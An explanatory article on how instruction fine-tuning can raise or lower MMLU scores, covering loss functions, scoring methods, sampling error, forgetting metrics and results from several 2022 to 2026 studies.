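# How supervised fine-tuning on instruction data can lower MMLU scores, and what this means for evaluation

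## What are instruction fine-tuning and MMLU?

Instruction fine-tuning is the training stage that teaches a language model to answer requests rather than just continue text. Developers give the model thousands of example prompts with good responses and adjust it until it produces similar responses. The model usually becomes better at following instructions, but it can become worse at tasks the examples didn't cover. Researchers often check for this with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. A model's MMLU score can fall after fine-tuning because it lost knowledge, because its way of answering changed, or because the training settings were badly chosen. People tend to blame overfitting for any such fall, although the term has a narrower meaning.

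### From pretraining to fine-tuning

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to each possible next token. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting base model has learned many facts, because they help it predict text such as encyclopedias and textbooks. But it is a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well produce a second question instead of an answer, as if it were continuing a list of exam questions.

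Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the method and changes the text. The developers take an instruction dataset, a collection of prompts paired with the responses the model should imitate, and train the model to predict those responses token by token. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as a sum over the response. Dividing by the number of response tokens $T$ gives the average:

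$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the prompt, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ of the response and $y_{<t}$ for the response tokens before it. The sum covers only the response. Developers usually mask the prompt, which means that the model receives it as input but its tokens don't count toward the loss.

If the model gives the three tokens of a reference response probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, their negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39, and the loss is the average, 0.77. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, the loss drops to 0.13. It would be zero if the model predicted every token with certainty. The loss depends only on these probabilities, so a weight change that raises them lowers the loss even if it also makes the model worse at recalling an unrelated fact.

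### A training run in numbers

Kopiczko and colleagues trained base models of 4 to 8 billion parameters (also called weights) on worked solutions to reasoning problems. One run used 3,200 examples for 16 epochs, or full passes through the training examples. They updated the weights after every example, so the run had an update budget of 3,200 × 16 = 51,200 weight updates. Averaging the loss over batches of 32 examples before each update would have reduced this to 1,600. One epoch over 51,200 examples, with an update after each example, has the same update budget as the original run, so researchers can compare repetition with fresh data at equal budgets.

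The learning rate sets the size of each update, and a schedule varies it over the run. Kopiczko and colleagues used a warm-up that raised the rate to its peak over the first 5,120 updates, or 10% of the run, and then lowered the rate along a cosine curve. If the curve ended at zero, as is usual, the rate was half its peak at update 28,160, and the last updates barely changed the weights.

Developers can save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, at any point in training. Saving one after each epoch of this run would give 16. But a checkpoint from the middle of a long run differs from the final checkpoint of a short one. After epoch 8 of this run, the learning rate is still at about 59% of its peak, whereas a run planned for 8 epochs would have lowered it to zero by then. Kopiczko and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate model for each combination of examples and epochs, starting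 from the base model each time and giving each run its own warm-up and schedule.

All of this assumes full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA might add the product of a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix. That leaves 131,072 numbers to train, or 0.8% of the original. This saves memory and limits how the model can change, which can help or hurt. Bakhtiari, Bashiri and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial-Instruction*, tried four sizes of LoRA on a 4-billion-parameter model, using questions about Panasonic technical documents. Accuracy was 28.5% before training, between 28.2% and 28.7% after LoRA, and 42.0% after full fine-tuning. The four LoRA runs they list differ only in the size of the added matrices, so an unsuitable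 learning rate might partly explain why accuracy barely changed.

### How MMLU works

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, built MMLU to measure what a model learned in pretraining. Students collected the questions from freely available sources, including practice material for graduate admission and medical licensing exams. The subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. Untrained crowd workers scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%. The paper lists 14,079 test questions, but the version researchers now generally use has 14,042.

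The usual MMLU prompt starts with a line naming the subject. Next come five example questions from that subject, each with its correct letter, then the question to be answered and the word "Answer:". Researchers call this five-shot evaluation. The examples show the model that it should respond with a single letter, but teach it little about the subject.

There are two main ways to score a model's answer to an MMLU question. In log-likelihood scoring, which Hendrycks and colleagues used, the software takes whichever of "A", "B", "C" and "D" the model gives the highest probability as its answer. The other way is to have the model write an answer and score the text, as in Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), where the model has to produce the letter itself. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* illustrates the difference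 with a model whose most probable next token is "Zygote", which is not among the options. Log-likelihood scoring ignores "Zygote" and awards the point if the right letter is more probable than the other three, while scoring the written answer gives zero.

Hugging Face ran both methods on the same models, along with a third that an early version of a popular evaluation program used, which compares the probabilities of the whole answers, letter and text together. The scores, in percent, include these:

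| Model | Probability of the letter | Written letter | Probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Changing the scoring method lowers LLaMA-65B's score by 15 points, putting it behind Falcon-40B, and raises Falcon-7B's by almost 10. The first two columns nearly agree because these are base models that have just seen five one-letter answers in the prompt. After SFT, the two columns may no longer agree, because a model trained on thousands of full-sentence responses may start its answer with a word where the scoring software expects a letter.

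MMLU scores still vary with the test format in recent models. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, reports that one base model scores 74.6% in its default MMLU format, 76.7% in the five-shot format and 48.0% in a cloze format. A cloze format typically hides the lettered options and compares the probabilities of the answer texts. Another model in the comparison scores 77.4% in the default format and 71.9% in the five-shot format, so which of the two models scores higher depends on the format. MMLU scores from before and after fine-tuning are therefore comparable only if the prompt, the examples and the marking stay the same.

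The strongest models have nearly saturated MMLU. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports scores of 89.1% for that model's base version and 86.5% to 87.8% for four other large open base models. Even MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten options per question, no longer separates the leading models. The top 15 models in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) all score 87% or more on it, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists it under "legacy" evaluations.

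MMLU can still show what a model has lost in fine-tuning, even though it no longer ranks the leading models, because the model is compared with its own earlier score. It suits this purpose because it covers many subjects that a typical instruction dataset doesn't, and log-likelihood scoring takes little compute. Most controlled studies of fine-tuning also use open models of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters, whose scores have more room to rise or fall. For instance, Bakhtiari and colleagues tested a model on all 14,042 questions before and after fine-tuning, and it scored 72.1% before.

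### Overfitting and forgetting

In the strict sense, overfitting means fitting the training examples so closely that error rises on held-out examples of the same kind. To detect it, researchers keep part of the instruction dataset out of training and compute the loss on it, called the validation loss, as the model trains. Kopiczko and colleagues set aside 1,000 examples for this. The model is overfitting when the validation loss starts rising while the training loss keeps falling.

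People also use the word when a model gets worse at the task its training examples teach, or at unrelated tests such as MMLU. These are separate measurements and may not change together. Validation loss depends on how much probability the model gives to each token of one reference response. A model that solves a maths problem by a different method from the reference can therefore have a high loss even when its answer is correct.

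When Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, for more epochs, its validation loss rose substantially, which is overfitting by the strict definition. Yet its accuracy on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions also rose. Its MMLU score fell below the base model's, but it fell less when they repeated 200 examples many times than when they made a single pass over a larger dataset with the same number of updates. Someone looking only at validation loss would have expected the repeated training to do more harm to both MMLU and the mathematics and science scores.

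Accuracy on the trained task can decline too. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on those reasoning tests peaked at 29.1% with 8 epochs and fell to 12.4% with 128. The number of training updates was fixed, so the 128-epoch run also used far fewer distinct examples, and the decline cannot be attributed to repetition alone.

When a model's score on an unrelated test drops after fine-tuning, the drop is called forgetting. The model now gets questions wrong that it got right before, whatever the cause. The term describes only the model's answers, so the knowledge may still be in its weights. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2025) measures this question by question, counting changes from right to wrong as forgetting and changes from wrong to right as "backward transfer".

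A change in the overall MMLU score shows only the difference between the number of questions a model newly gets wrong and the number it newly gets right. Suppose a model answers 65% of MMLU correctly, and fine-tuning turns 900 right answers wrong and 620 wrong answers right. The score drops by 280 questions, or 2.0 points, although the model now misses 6.4% of the test that it used to get right. Some of those changes will be due to chance. If a model guesses at random among the four options, independently before and after fine-tuning, the chance that it goes from right to wrong is ¼ × ¾, about 19%, and the reverse is equally likely. Question-level counts therefore overstate forgetting on questions the model never knew, while the overall score understates it wherever gains offset losses.

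### The sampling error of one score

Even a model that has not changed would score a little differently on a different set of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool that nobody sees, and asks how far the score on the draw is likely to lie from the score on the pool. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions is

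$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side.

At 65% accuracy on the full MMLU test, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35 / 14{,}042} = 0.0040$, or 0.4 percentage points, and the interval runs from 64.2% to 65.8%. On a sample of 200 questions, which some researchers use to save time, the standard error is 3.4 points and the interval runs from 58.4% to 71.6%. The full test has about 70 times as many questions as the sample, but its standard error is only about eight times smaller, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. A single MMLU subject can have as few as 100 test questions, which gives a standard error of 4.8 points, so a fall of several points in one subject is weak evidence of a real decline by itself.

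Miller's interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which can make it unreliable for small samples, as the 2025 paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* argues. The problem is slight at 200 questions and 65% accuracy, where the Wilson interval, a common alternative for small samples, is close to Miller's, at 58.2% to 71.3%. It becomes serious with a few dozen questions, or with scores near 0% or 100%. Miller also warns that the formula assumes independent questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error adjusted for this grouping was three times the simple one. Most MMLU questions stand alone, so the simple standard error is a fair starting point.

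The standard error covers only the chance variation in which questions were selected. Stanford HAI puts MMLU's sensitivity to prompt wording at around 4% to 5%, about ten times the standard error on the full test, and adding questions does not reduce this sensitivity. Comparing a model with an earlier checkpoint on the same questions requires a different formula, because both scores depend on the same easy and hard questions.

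## How much does instruction fine-tuning lower MMLU?

Instruction fine-tuning often doesn't lower MMLU scores. In the studies described below, changes in five-shot scores ranged from a 14-point gain to a 14-point loss. Weak base models tended to gain the most, while stronger models' scores usually changed by less than three points. The most consistent large losses, between 3 and 13 points, come from an experiment that trained models on several narrow tasks in a row.

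### Early results, 2022 to 2023

Early work found that instruction fine-tuning raised MMLU scores. In *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, Chung, Hou and colleagues (2022) reported higher MMLU scores after training models on Flan, a large collection of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions.

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, tried a wider range of instruction datasets. They fully fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA-13B, Meta's 13-billion-parameter base model, on each of 12 datasets for two epochs. One dataset was a 100,000-example sample of Flan V2, the second version of the Flan collection. They ran MMLU both five-shot and zero-shot, with no example questions in the zero-shot prompt. To measure how well the models handled ordinary requests, they had GPT-4 compare each model's responses to 805 prompts with those of Davinci-003, an older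 OpenAI model. The last column gives the percentage of comparisons the fine-tuned model won.

| Training data | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, five-shot | Five-shot change | Wins against Davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.3 | 46.4 | – | – |
| Flan V2 | 50.6 | 51.2 | +4.8 | 3.2 |
| SuperNI | 49.7 | 50.3 | +3.9 | 4.2 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 47.7 | +1.3 | 70.5 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 46.9 | 47.1 | +0.7 | 63.1 |
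| Alpaca | 45.0 | 46.9 | +0.5 | 21.9 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 46.4 | 45.7 | −0.7 | 8.4 |
| CoT | 44.2 | 45.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| Dolly | 45.6 | 45.1 | −1.3 | 13.7 |
| Code-Alpaca | 42.5 | 44.3 | −2.1 | 15.8 |
| Baize | 43.7 | 41.6 | −4.8 | 21.9 |
| Open Assistant 1 | 43.3 | 36.7 | −9.7 | 58.1 |
| Self-instruct | 30.4 | 32.1 | −14.3 | 5.0 |

Fine-tuning raised the zero-shot score with 11 of the 12 datasets but lowered the five-shot score with seven of them. Part of the reason is that the base model scores 4.1 points higher when it sees five questions with their answers, so the five-shot comparison has a higher baseline. The zero-shot gains include improvement from learning to answer in the expected form, which a better prompt can also achieve.

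The model trained on Open Assistant 1, a set of conversations written by volunteers, scored 36.7% with five examples in the prompt but 43.3% with none. It could evidently still answer many of the questions it missed in the five-shot test, so lost knowledge probably doesn't explain most of its 9.7-point drop on that test.

MMLU scores also had little to do with how well the models handled ordinary requests. Flan V2 produced the best MMLU score but the worst record against Davinci-003, while Open Assistant 1 produced one of the best records but nearly the worst five-shot MMLU score. A model can still do well on both. Training on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations that users had shared, improved MMLU and produced a model that won 70.5% of its comparisons with Davinci-003. Self-instruct, which an early version of GPT-3 had generated, produced the worst MMLU score. Its model also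 declined on most of the other tests, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the data was poor.

The same study shows how much the result depends on the starting model. Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA models of four sizes on a mixture of seven of the datasets. Five-shot MMLU rose by 13.3 points for the 7B model, 5.5 for the 13B and 0.5 for the 30B, but fell by 2.5 for the 65B. The two largest models had a lower learning rate and shorter training sequences, so size was not the only difference between the models.

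The strength of the base model seems to matter more than its size. Llama-2 7B, which Meta pretrained on twice as much text as LLaMA-7B, started at 46.1%, close to LLaMA-13B's 46.4%. It gained 4.4 points from the mixture, compared with 5.5 for LLaMA-13B and 13.3 for LLaMA-7B. Llama-2 13B started at 55.5% and lost 0.9 points. A model that starts at 34%, as LLaMA-7B did, may have learned many answers that it can't yet produce on request. A model that starts at 63% has less to gain from learning to produce such answers, and it can lose more points.

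Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, found much bigger losses. They trained models on five tasks one after another: simplifying a text, replying with empathy, writing a question that a passage answers, explaining how sentences relate, and writing a headline under constraints such as including a given word. At each stage the model trained for three epochs on examples of the current task only. The training did work, in that scores on the new tasks rose, but five-shot MMLU fell in every model:

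| Model | Before | After five tasks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 37.3 | 24.1 | −13.2 |
| mT0-3.7B | 31.0 | 20.1 | −10.9 |
| Alpaca-7B | 39.3 | 29.9 | −9.4 |
| BLOOMZ-7.1B | 33.1 | 25.6 | −7.5 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 29.4 | 24.8 | −4.6 |
| BLOOMZ-1.1B | 27.2 | 23.8 | −3.4 |

Random guessing scores 25%, so most of these models ended at about the level of chance, which limits what the table can show about model size. Luo and colleagues reported that forgetting got worse as BLOOMZ grew from 1.1 to 7.1 billion parameters. This may be because BLOOMZ-1.1B began only about two points above chance and so had little above-chance performance to lose, as they also suggest. mT0-3.7B scored 20.1%, well below what would be expected if it had merely lost its knowledge and were guessing at random.

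Other writers sometimes quote this study's summary measure as if it were in percentage points. It is a relative loss, which Luo and colleagues computed after each of the five stages and then averaged. With $R_0$ as the score before training and $R_m$ as the score after task $m$, the value for one group of subjects is

$$FG = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\frac{R_0 - R_m}{R_0} \times 100\%$$

LLaMA-7B's score fell by 13.2 points from 37.3, a relative loss of about 35% by the final stage. Its average relative loss over all five stages was nearly the same, at 34.6%, so most of the drop must have come early. Luo and colleagues do report a steep fall after the first task.

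The two 2023 studies also report different five-shot scores for LLaMA-7B before fine-tuning, 33.8% in one and 37.3% in the other. This 3.5-point gap is larger than many of the effects in this section, so only the changes within a study are worth comparing.

### Counting flips instead of comparing averages

Harmon examined whether released models show losses like these. The study covers almost 30 combinations of model and training method and compares each trained model with the checkpoint it started from. It uses 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, divided into close to 100 subject areas.

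The study counts flips on individual questions, because knowing one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another. Let $a_i^{\text{pre}}$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly before training and 0 if it doesn't, and let $a_i^{\text{post}}$ be the same after training. Over $N$ questions, forgetting $F$ and backward transfer $BT$ are the shares that flip in each direction:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=1,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=0\} \qquad BT = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=0,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=1\}$$

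Some flips happen only because the model guessed luckily once and unluckily the other time. To estimate their number, Harmon assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the $k$ options. Every wrong answer is then a failed guess, and for every $k-1$ failed guesses there should be one lucky one. A model with accuracy $\bar a$ therefore gets a share $(1-\bar a)/(k-1)$ of the questions right by luck. Multiplying this by the share of wrong answers after training gives the expected number of lucky answers that turn wrong. The calculation for flips in the other direction comes out the same:

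$$F_{\text{chance}} = BT_{\text{chance}} = \frac{(1-\bar a^{\text{pre}})(1-\bar a^{\text{post}})}{k-1}$$

The adjusted measures subtract this from the raw counts and replace any negative result with zero:

$$F_{\text{true}} = \max(F - F_{\text{chance}},\, 0) \qquad BT_{\text{true}} = \max(BT - BT_{\text{chance}},\, 0)$$

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and no question flips from wrong to right. Raw forgetting is 10 points. Before training, 20% of the answers were wrong, so about 6.7% were lucky. After training, 30% are wrong, and 30% of 6.7% is 2%. Adjusted forgetting is therefore 10 − 2 = 8 points. (The paper's text gives about 6 for this example, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

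The correction matters more when questions flip both ways. In the previous section's example, a model fell from 65% to 63% on MMLU because 900 right answers (6.4% of the test) turned wrong and 620 wrong answers (4.4%) turned right. Under the formula, guessing accounts for 4.3% in each direction, which leaves 2.1% forgetting and 0.1% backward transfer. The difference between the two is still the 2-point fall in accuracy, because the formula subtracts the same amount from both. This holds unless one of the measures has been cut off at zero.

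The correction probably removes too little, though, because it treats the questions a model guessed before training as no more likely than any others to be wrong afterwards. In practice, the model usually still doesn't know the answers to those questions. Under the know-or-guess assumption, a model with 65% accuracy that learns and forgets nothing guesses on 46.7% of the questions. If it guesses afresh each time, 3/16 of those will flip from right to wrong, which is 8.8% of the test. The formula removes only 4.1%, so the remaining 4.7% would look like forgetting.

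Real models tend to pick the same wrong option each time, which reduces the number of flips. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that Harmon suspects barely changed from its starting point, gives a rough idea of the remaining noise, with 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer. Smaller models guess more often, so their noise is probably higher.

### What released models lose and gain

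For instruction tuning, Harmon compared nine released models with their base versions. Qwen2.5 is a family of general models from Alibaba, and the Qwen2.5-Coder models had extra pretraining on code before their instruction tuning. These are the adjusted figures over all the benchmarks that suit base models, in percent:

| Instruction-tuned model | Forgetting | Backward transfer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
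| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.5 | 10.5 | +2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.0 | 8.9 | +0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 6.7 | 8.2 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 13.0 | 7.4 | −5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 10.9 | 9.3 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 8.9 | 8.6 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 8.4 | 7.6 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 | +0.6 |

Harmon calls this low-to-moderate forgetting. In seven of the nine models, the gains and losses differ by two points or less, so an average score can look stable while 7% to 11% of the answers get worse. Larger models forget less in both Qwen families. Backward transfer also falls with size in the general Qwen2.5 models, from 10.5% to 8.2%, but shows no clear trend in the Coder models.

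Forgetting is highest in the categories that the study labels culture and knowledge. In culture, it runs from 11.7% to 16.5% in the Qwen2.5 models and reaches 25.3% in Llama 3.1 8B. However, the culture category is narrower than its name suggests. It has only two tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations, both from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The knowledge category combines two MMLU subjects with a reading test and a task about counting objects. In the general Qwen2.5 models, forgetting in this category rises from 6.8% at 3B to 23.4% at 14B before falling to 15.3% at 32B, so the benefit of size doesn't hold in every category.

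Mathematics improves the most. Backward transfer there is between 14% and 22% in all nine models, against 4% to 9% forgetting.

The liberal arts category is the closest to a plain MMLU score because it contains only MMLU subjects, 19 in all, such as history, law and psychology. In the four general Qwen2.5 models, from smallest to largest, forgetting in this category is 8.7%, 6.6%, 5.3% and 5.3%, and backward transfer is 7.2%, 5.7%, 5.6% and 4.6%. The net change therefore ranges from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 0.3. Llama 3.1 8B gained about 2 points, and Qwen2.5-Coder 3B lost about 8.

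These comparisons favour the instruction-tuned models because Harmon prompted them differently. On MMLU, Harmon gave the base models example questions and had them answer directly, while the tuned models reasoned step by step first. Such reasoning helps most with calculation, so some of the gain in mathematics may come from the prompt, though Harmon attributes much of the backward transfer to models making better use of existing knowledge. The small losses in liberal arts occurred despite the tuned models' advantage.

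Other kinds of training gave a wider range of results. Extra pretraining on code caused 6% to 8% forgetting in the Qwen2.5 models, and extra pretraining on mathematics caused 12.9% in the 7B model. Training instruction-tuned models on small sets of reasoning examples caused 2.6% to 7.7% forgetting. With large sets, forgetting ranged from 1.3% for INTELLECT-2 to 28.8% for OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems. Two models trained to reason about code showed 14.9% and 17.7% forgetting. Harmon read some of the code models' outputs and found answers inside Python code, or given as numbers where the test required letters. The marking software counts such answers as wrong even when they are correct.

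### Two plain measurements from 2026

The simplest evidence is a full MMLU run before and after fine-tuning, which Bakhtiari and colleagues report for their Panasonic experiments. They started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions, and fine-tuned all its weights twice with the same settings, using a different set of multiple-choice questions each time. The open model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct generated one set of 12,557 training examples, and Claude Opus 4.6 generated the other set of 25,252.

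| MMLU category | Score before | Change after Qwen-written data | Change after Claude-written data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 63.66 | −2.53 | +0.19 |
| Social sciences | 81.38 | −0.94 | −0.10 |
| STEM | 72.53 | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| Other | 75.41 | −0.84 | −0.32 |
| All 14,042 questions | 72.13 | −1.26 | −0.05 |

Fine-tuning on the Qwen-written data lowered the MMLU score by 1.26 points, or about 177 questions. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, the standard error of their difference is 0.54 points, so the drop is more than twice what chance in the choice of questions would typically produce. Fine-tuning on the Claude-written data lowered the score by 0.05 points, or seven questions, which is indistinguishable from no change, but it raised accuracy on that dataset's held-out Panasonic questions by about 15 points. A large gain on the trained task therefore doesn't have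 to come with a lower MMLU score.

The 1.26-point loss is also uneven across subjects. Humanities has 4,705 questions and accounts for about 119 of the 177 correct answers lost, while the STEM score hardly changed. Bakhtiari and colleagues trace much of the humanities loss to a fall of roughly 10 points on subjects about moral reasoning. One of these, "moral scenarios", has 895 questions, so a 10-point fall there alone would explain about half of the overall drop. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that the model had become slightly worse at everything.

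Bakhtiari and colleagues suggest that the Claude-written data lowered MMLU less because it was of higher quality. They discarded 43% of the raw Qwen-written questions for formatting faults, against 0.5% of the Claude-written ones. But the sets also differed in size, and the study reports one MMLU result for each. A second run on the same data might have given a somewhat different drop in score.

### Why sequential experiments show larger losses

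Harmon contrasts the modest forgetting in released models with the greater forgetting in earlier experiments that trained on one task after another, including the one by Luo and colleagues. The two kinds of study differ in several ways that probably contribute to this gap.

The most important factor is the breadth of the training data. In the sequential experiment, each stage consisted of a single kind of task, such as writing headlines, and none of the data gave the model practice at answering exam questions. Developers who want a general assistant train on many kinds of request at once, often including mathematics and factual questions. Luo and colleagues tested a small version of this by mixing 10,000 general instruction examples into the five tasks. LLaMA-7B's score on the humanities part of MMLU fell from 34.7% to 26.8% without the general examples and to about 30% with them, so the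 mixture prevented roughly 40% of the loss. Alpaca-7B, which is LLaMA-7B after fine-tuning on 52,000 general instruction examples, also lost less over the five tasks than LLaMA-7B did.

Harmon's own results support this explanation. The released models with the largest losses specialize in mathematics or code, and OpenMath2's 28.8% loss is far larger than any in the instruction-tuning table. So a released model can forget a lot if its training data is narrow enough. The Panasonic experiments show that narrow data isn't always so harmful, but they involved a single stage of training and multiple-choice questions.

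Each new stage in a sequential experiment also adds more weight updates and moves the model further from where it began, with no return to earlier material. Scores in BLOOMZ-7.1B kept declining as Luo and colleagues added tasks. (A later section deals with how the length of training affects the loss.)

The final reason is which models get measured. A developer can try several datasets and settings, check each result on MMLU and similar tests, and release the one that did best. Models that lost ten points never become public. Researchers who study forgetting, by contrast, report the losses they find, and may choose a sequence of tasks because it is likely to produce them. Comparisons of released models therefore probably understate how much a first attempt at fine-tuning would lower MMLU scores.

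Developers also commonly follow SFT with preference training, in which the model learns from comparisons between responses, and this may restore some of the MMLU score lost during SFT. Scores for released instruction-tuned models reflect the whole pipeline, so they can't show how much the score had fallen by the end of SFT.

### What an MMLU average misses

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tested SFT and preference training separately and measured far more than factual knowledge. They trained seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. For SFT they used 60,000 examples, half of them from a specialist field, either law or medicine. For preference training they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. They also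 applied DPO after SFT. Each stage lasted one epoch.

Their tests draw on 28 existing benchmarks and fall into three groups. The first measures what a model can do when prompted well, including factual knowledge, reasoning, use of a supplied text, and performance in other languages. The second measures what it does by default, such as how long its answers are, how much of the relevant information they include, and when it refuses. The third measures how reliably it follows instructions, for example when it must keep to a format, use tools, or act on a request from earlier in the conversation.

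Thede and colleagues report relative changes, so a 10% loss takes a score of 70% down to 63%. In a test that matched the training conditions, average forgetting was 12.7% after SFT and 2.7% after DPO. Applying DPO after SFT recovered part of the loss, especially in default behaviour. This is consistent with later stages of a release pipeline hiding some of the damage from SFT.

Factual knowledge and skills were not where SFT did the most harm. In the legal experiments, this category fell by 4.3% in the Llama models and 11.3% in the Gemma models and stayed stable in the Qwen models, and mathematics and coding tests accounted for most of the decline. Other changes were much larger:

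| Capability after SFT on legal data | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | −4.3% | −11.3% |
| Relevant information covered in answers | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Keeping track of a conversation | −16.6% | −10.2% |
| Length and detail of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% |

Performance in other languages fell by as much as 29.4% in the Llama models, while the Gemma models were largely unaffected. But the Gemma models became far more likely to refuse requests that left out needed information, and their compliance with such requests fell by 54.9%.

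None of this has to affect an MMLU score. The standard test asks separate questions in English and needs a single letter in reply, so a model can become worse in Swahili or forget what the user said two messages ago without losing points. Thede and colleagues trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data. Its score rose by 0.4% on the harder MMLU-Pro and by 0.7% on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a word limit. But its performance across languages fell by 16.4%.

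Unlike in Harmon's comparison, size did not consistently protect against losses in these experiments. Nor were the losses clearly due to specialist data. When Thede and colleagues replaced the legal mixture with an equal amount of general instruction data, some capabilities held up better and others worse. This is a reason not to rely on broad data alone, although their legal mixture was already half general data and so very different from training on headlines.

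Fourteen of the 52 measurements relied on a model as judge, which could have introduced errors, but the relative changes varied little among ten different judges, with an average standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Deciding which changes count as losses is harder. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some are trade-offs that depend on the application, and a lawyer may well prefer the shorter answers. Every model had also already been through its developer's own instruction training, so some of what it lost was behaviour learned there rather than in pretraining.

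## Is the drop overfitting, lost knowledge or a changed way of answering?

A changed way of answering probably explains much of what a model seems to lose in fine-tuning, because researchers who try to recover it often get most of it back. Models can also lose facts, mainly through long training on facts that are new to them. Overfitting in the strict sense is the most commonly named cause of lower MMLU scores, but it has the weakest support. Most of the experiments below tested short factual answers instead of MMLU, because such answers make it easier to tell whether a model knew a fact before training.

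### What each explanation predicts

If overfitting causes the drop, validation loss should start rising around when the MMLU score starts falling, and repeated examples should lower the score more than fresh ones. As noted earlier, Kopiczko and colleagues found that repeating examples lowered MMLU scores less than using fresh ones, even though it raised validation loss. They trained only on reasoning problems, so overfitting might still contribute to the drop with other data.

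If the model has lost knowledge, small fixes should not restore the score. A better prompt can't supply facts that are no longer in the weights, and a little more training can't either, unless the new examples reveal the tested facts.

If fine-tuning changed only how the model answers, the score should recover with another prompt, another scoring method or a little further training on unrelated material. Recovery shows that the model still had the knowledge, but a failure to recover is weaker evidence that the knowledge was lost, because a different prompt might have worked.

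### When the scoring method misses the answer

Log-likelihood scoring depends only on the first token of the answer, so if a chat model begins with "Sure", the letter it ranks highest there may not be the one it goes on to choose. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often this happens in six instruction-tuned models. They gave the models MMLU questions without examples, asked for a single letter, and used a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in each written answer. All figures are percentages:

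| Model | Questions where the two methods disagree | Score from written answer | Score from first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B Chat | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama-2 13B Chat | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |

The two smaller Llama models score 6 to 7 points lower when graded on the first token of their answers, a gap as large as many of the drops in the previous section. The gap is under one point for the Mistral and Mixtral models. These results compare scoring methods on finished models, so they don't show how much of any drop came from fine-tuning.

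Written answers can also understate what a model knows. Llama-2 7B Chat refused every question in "moral scenarios", a subject that makes up 6.4% of MMLU. Still, *Look at the Text* (2024) found that the written answers of instruction-tuned models varied less than their first-token choices when the prompt changed.

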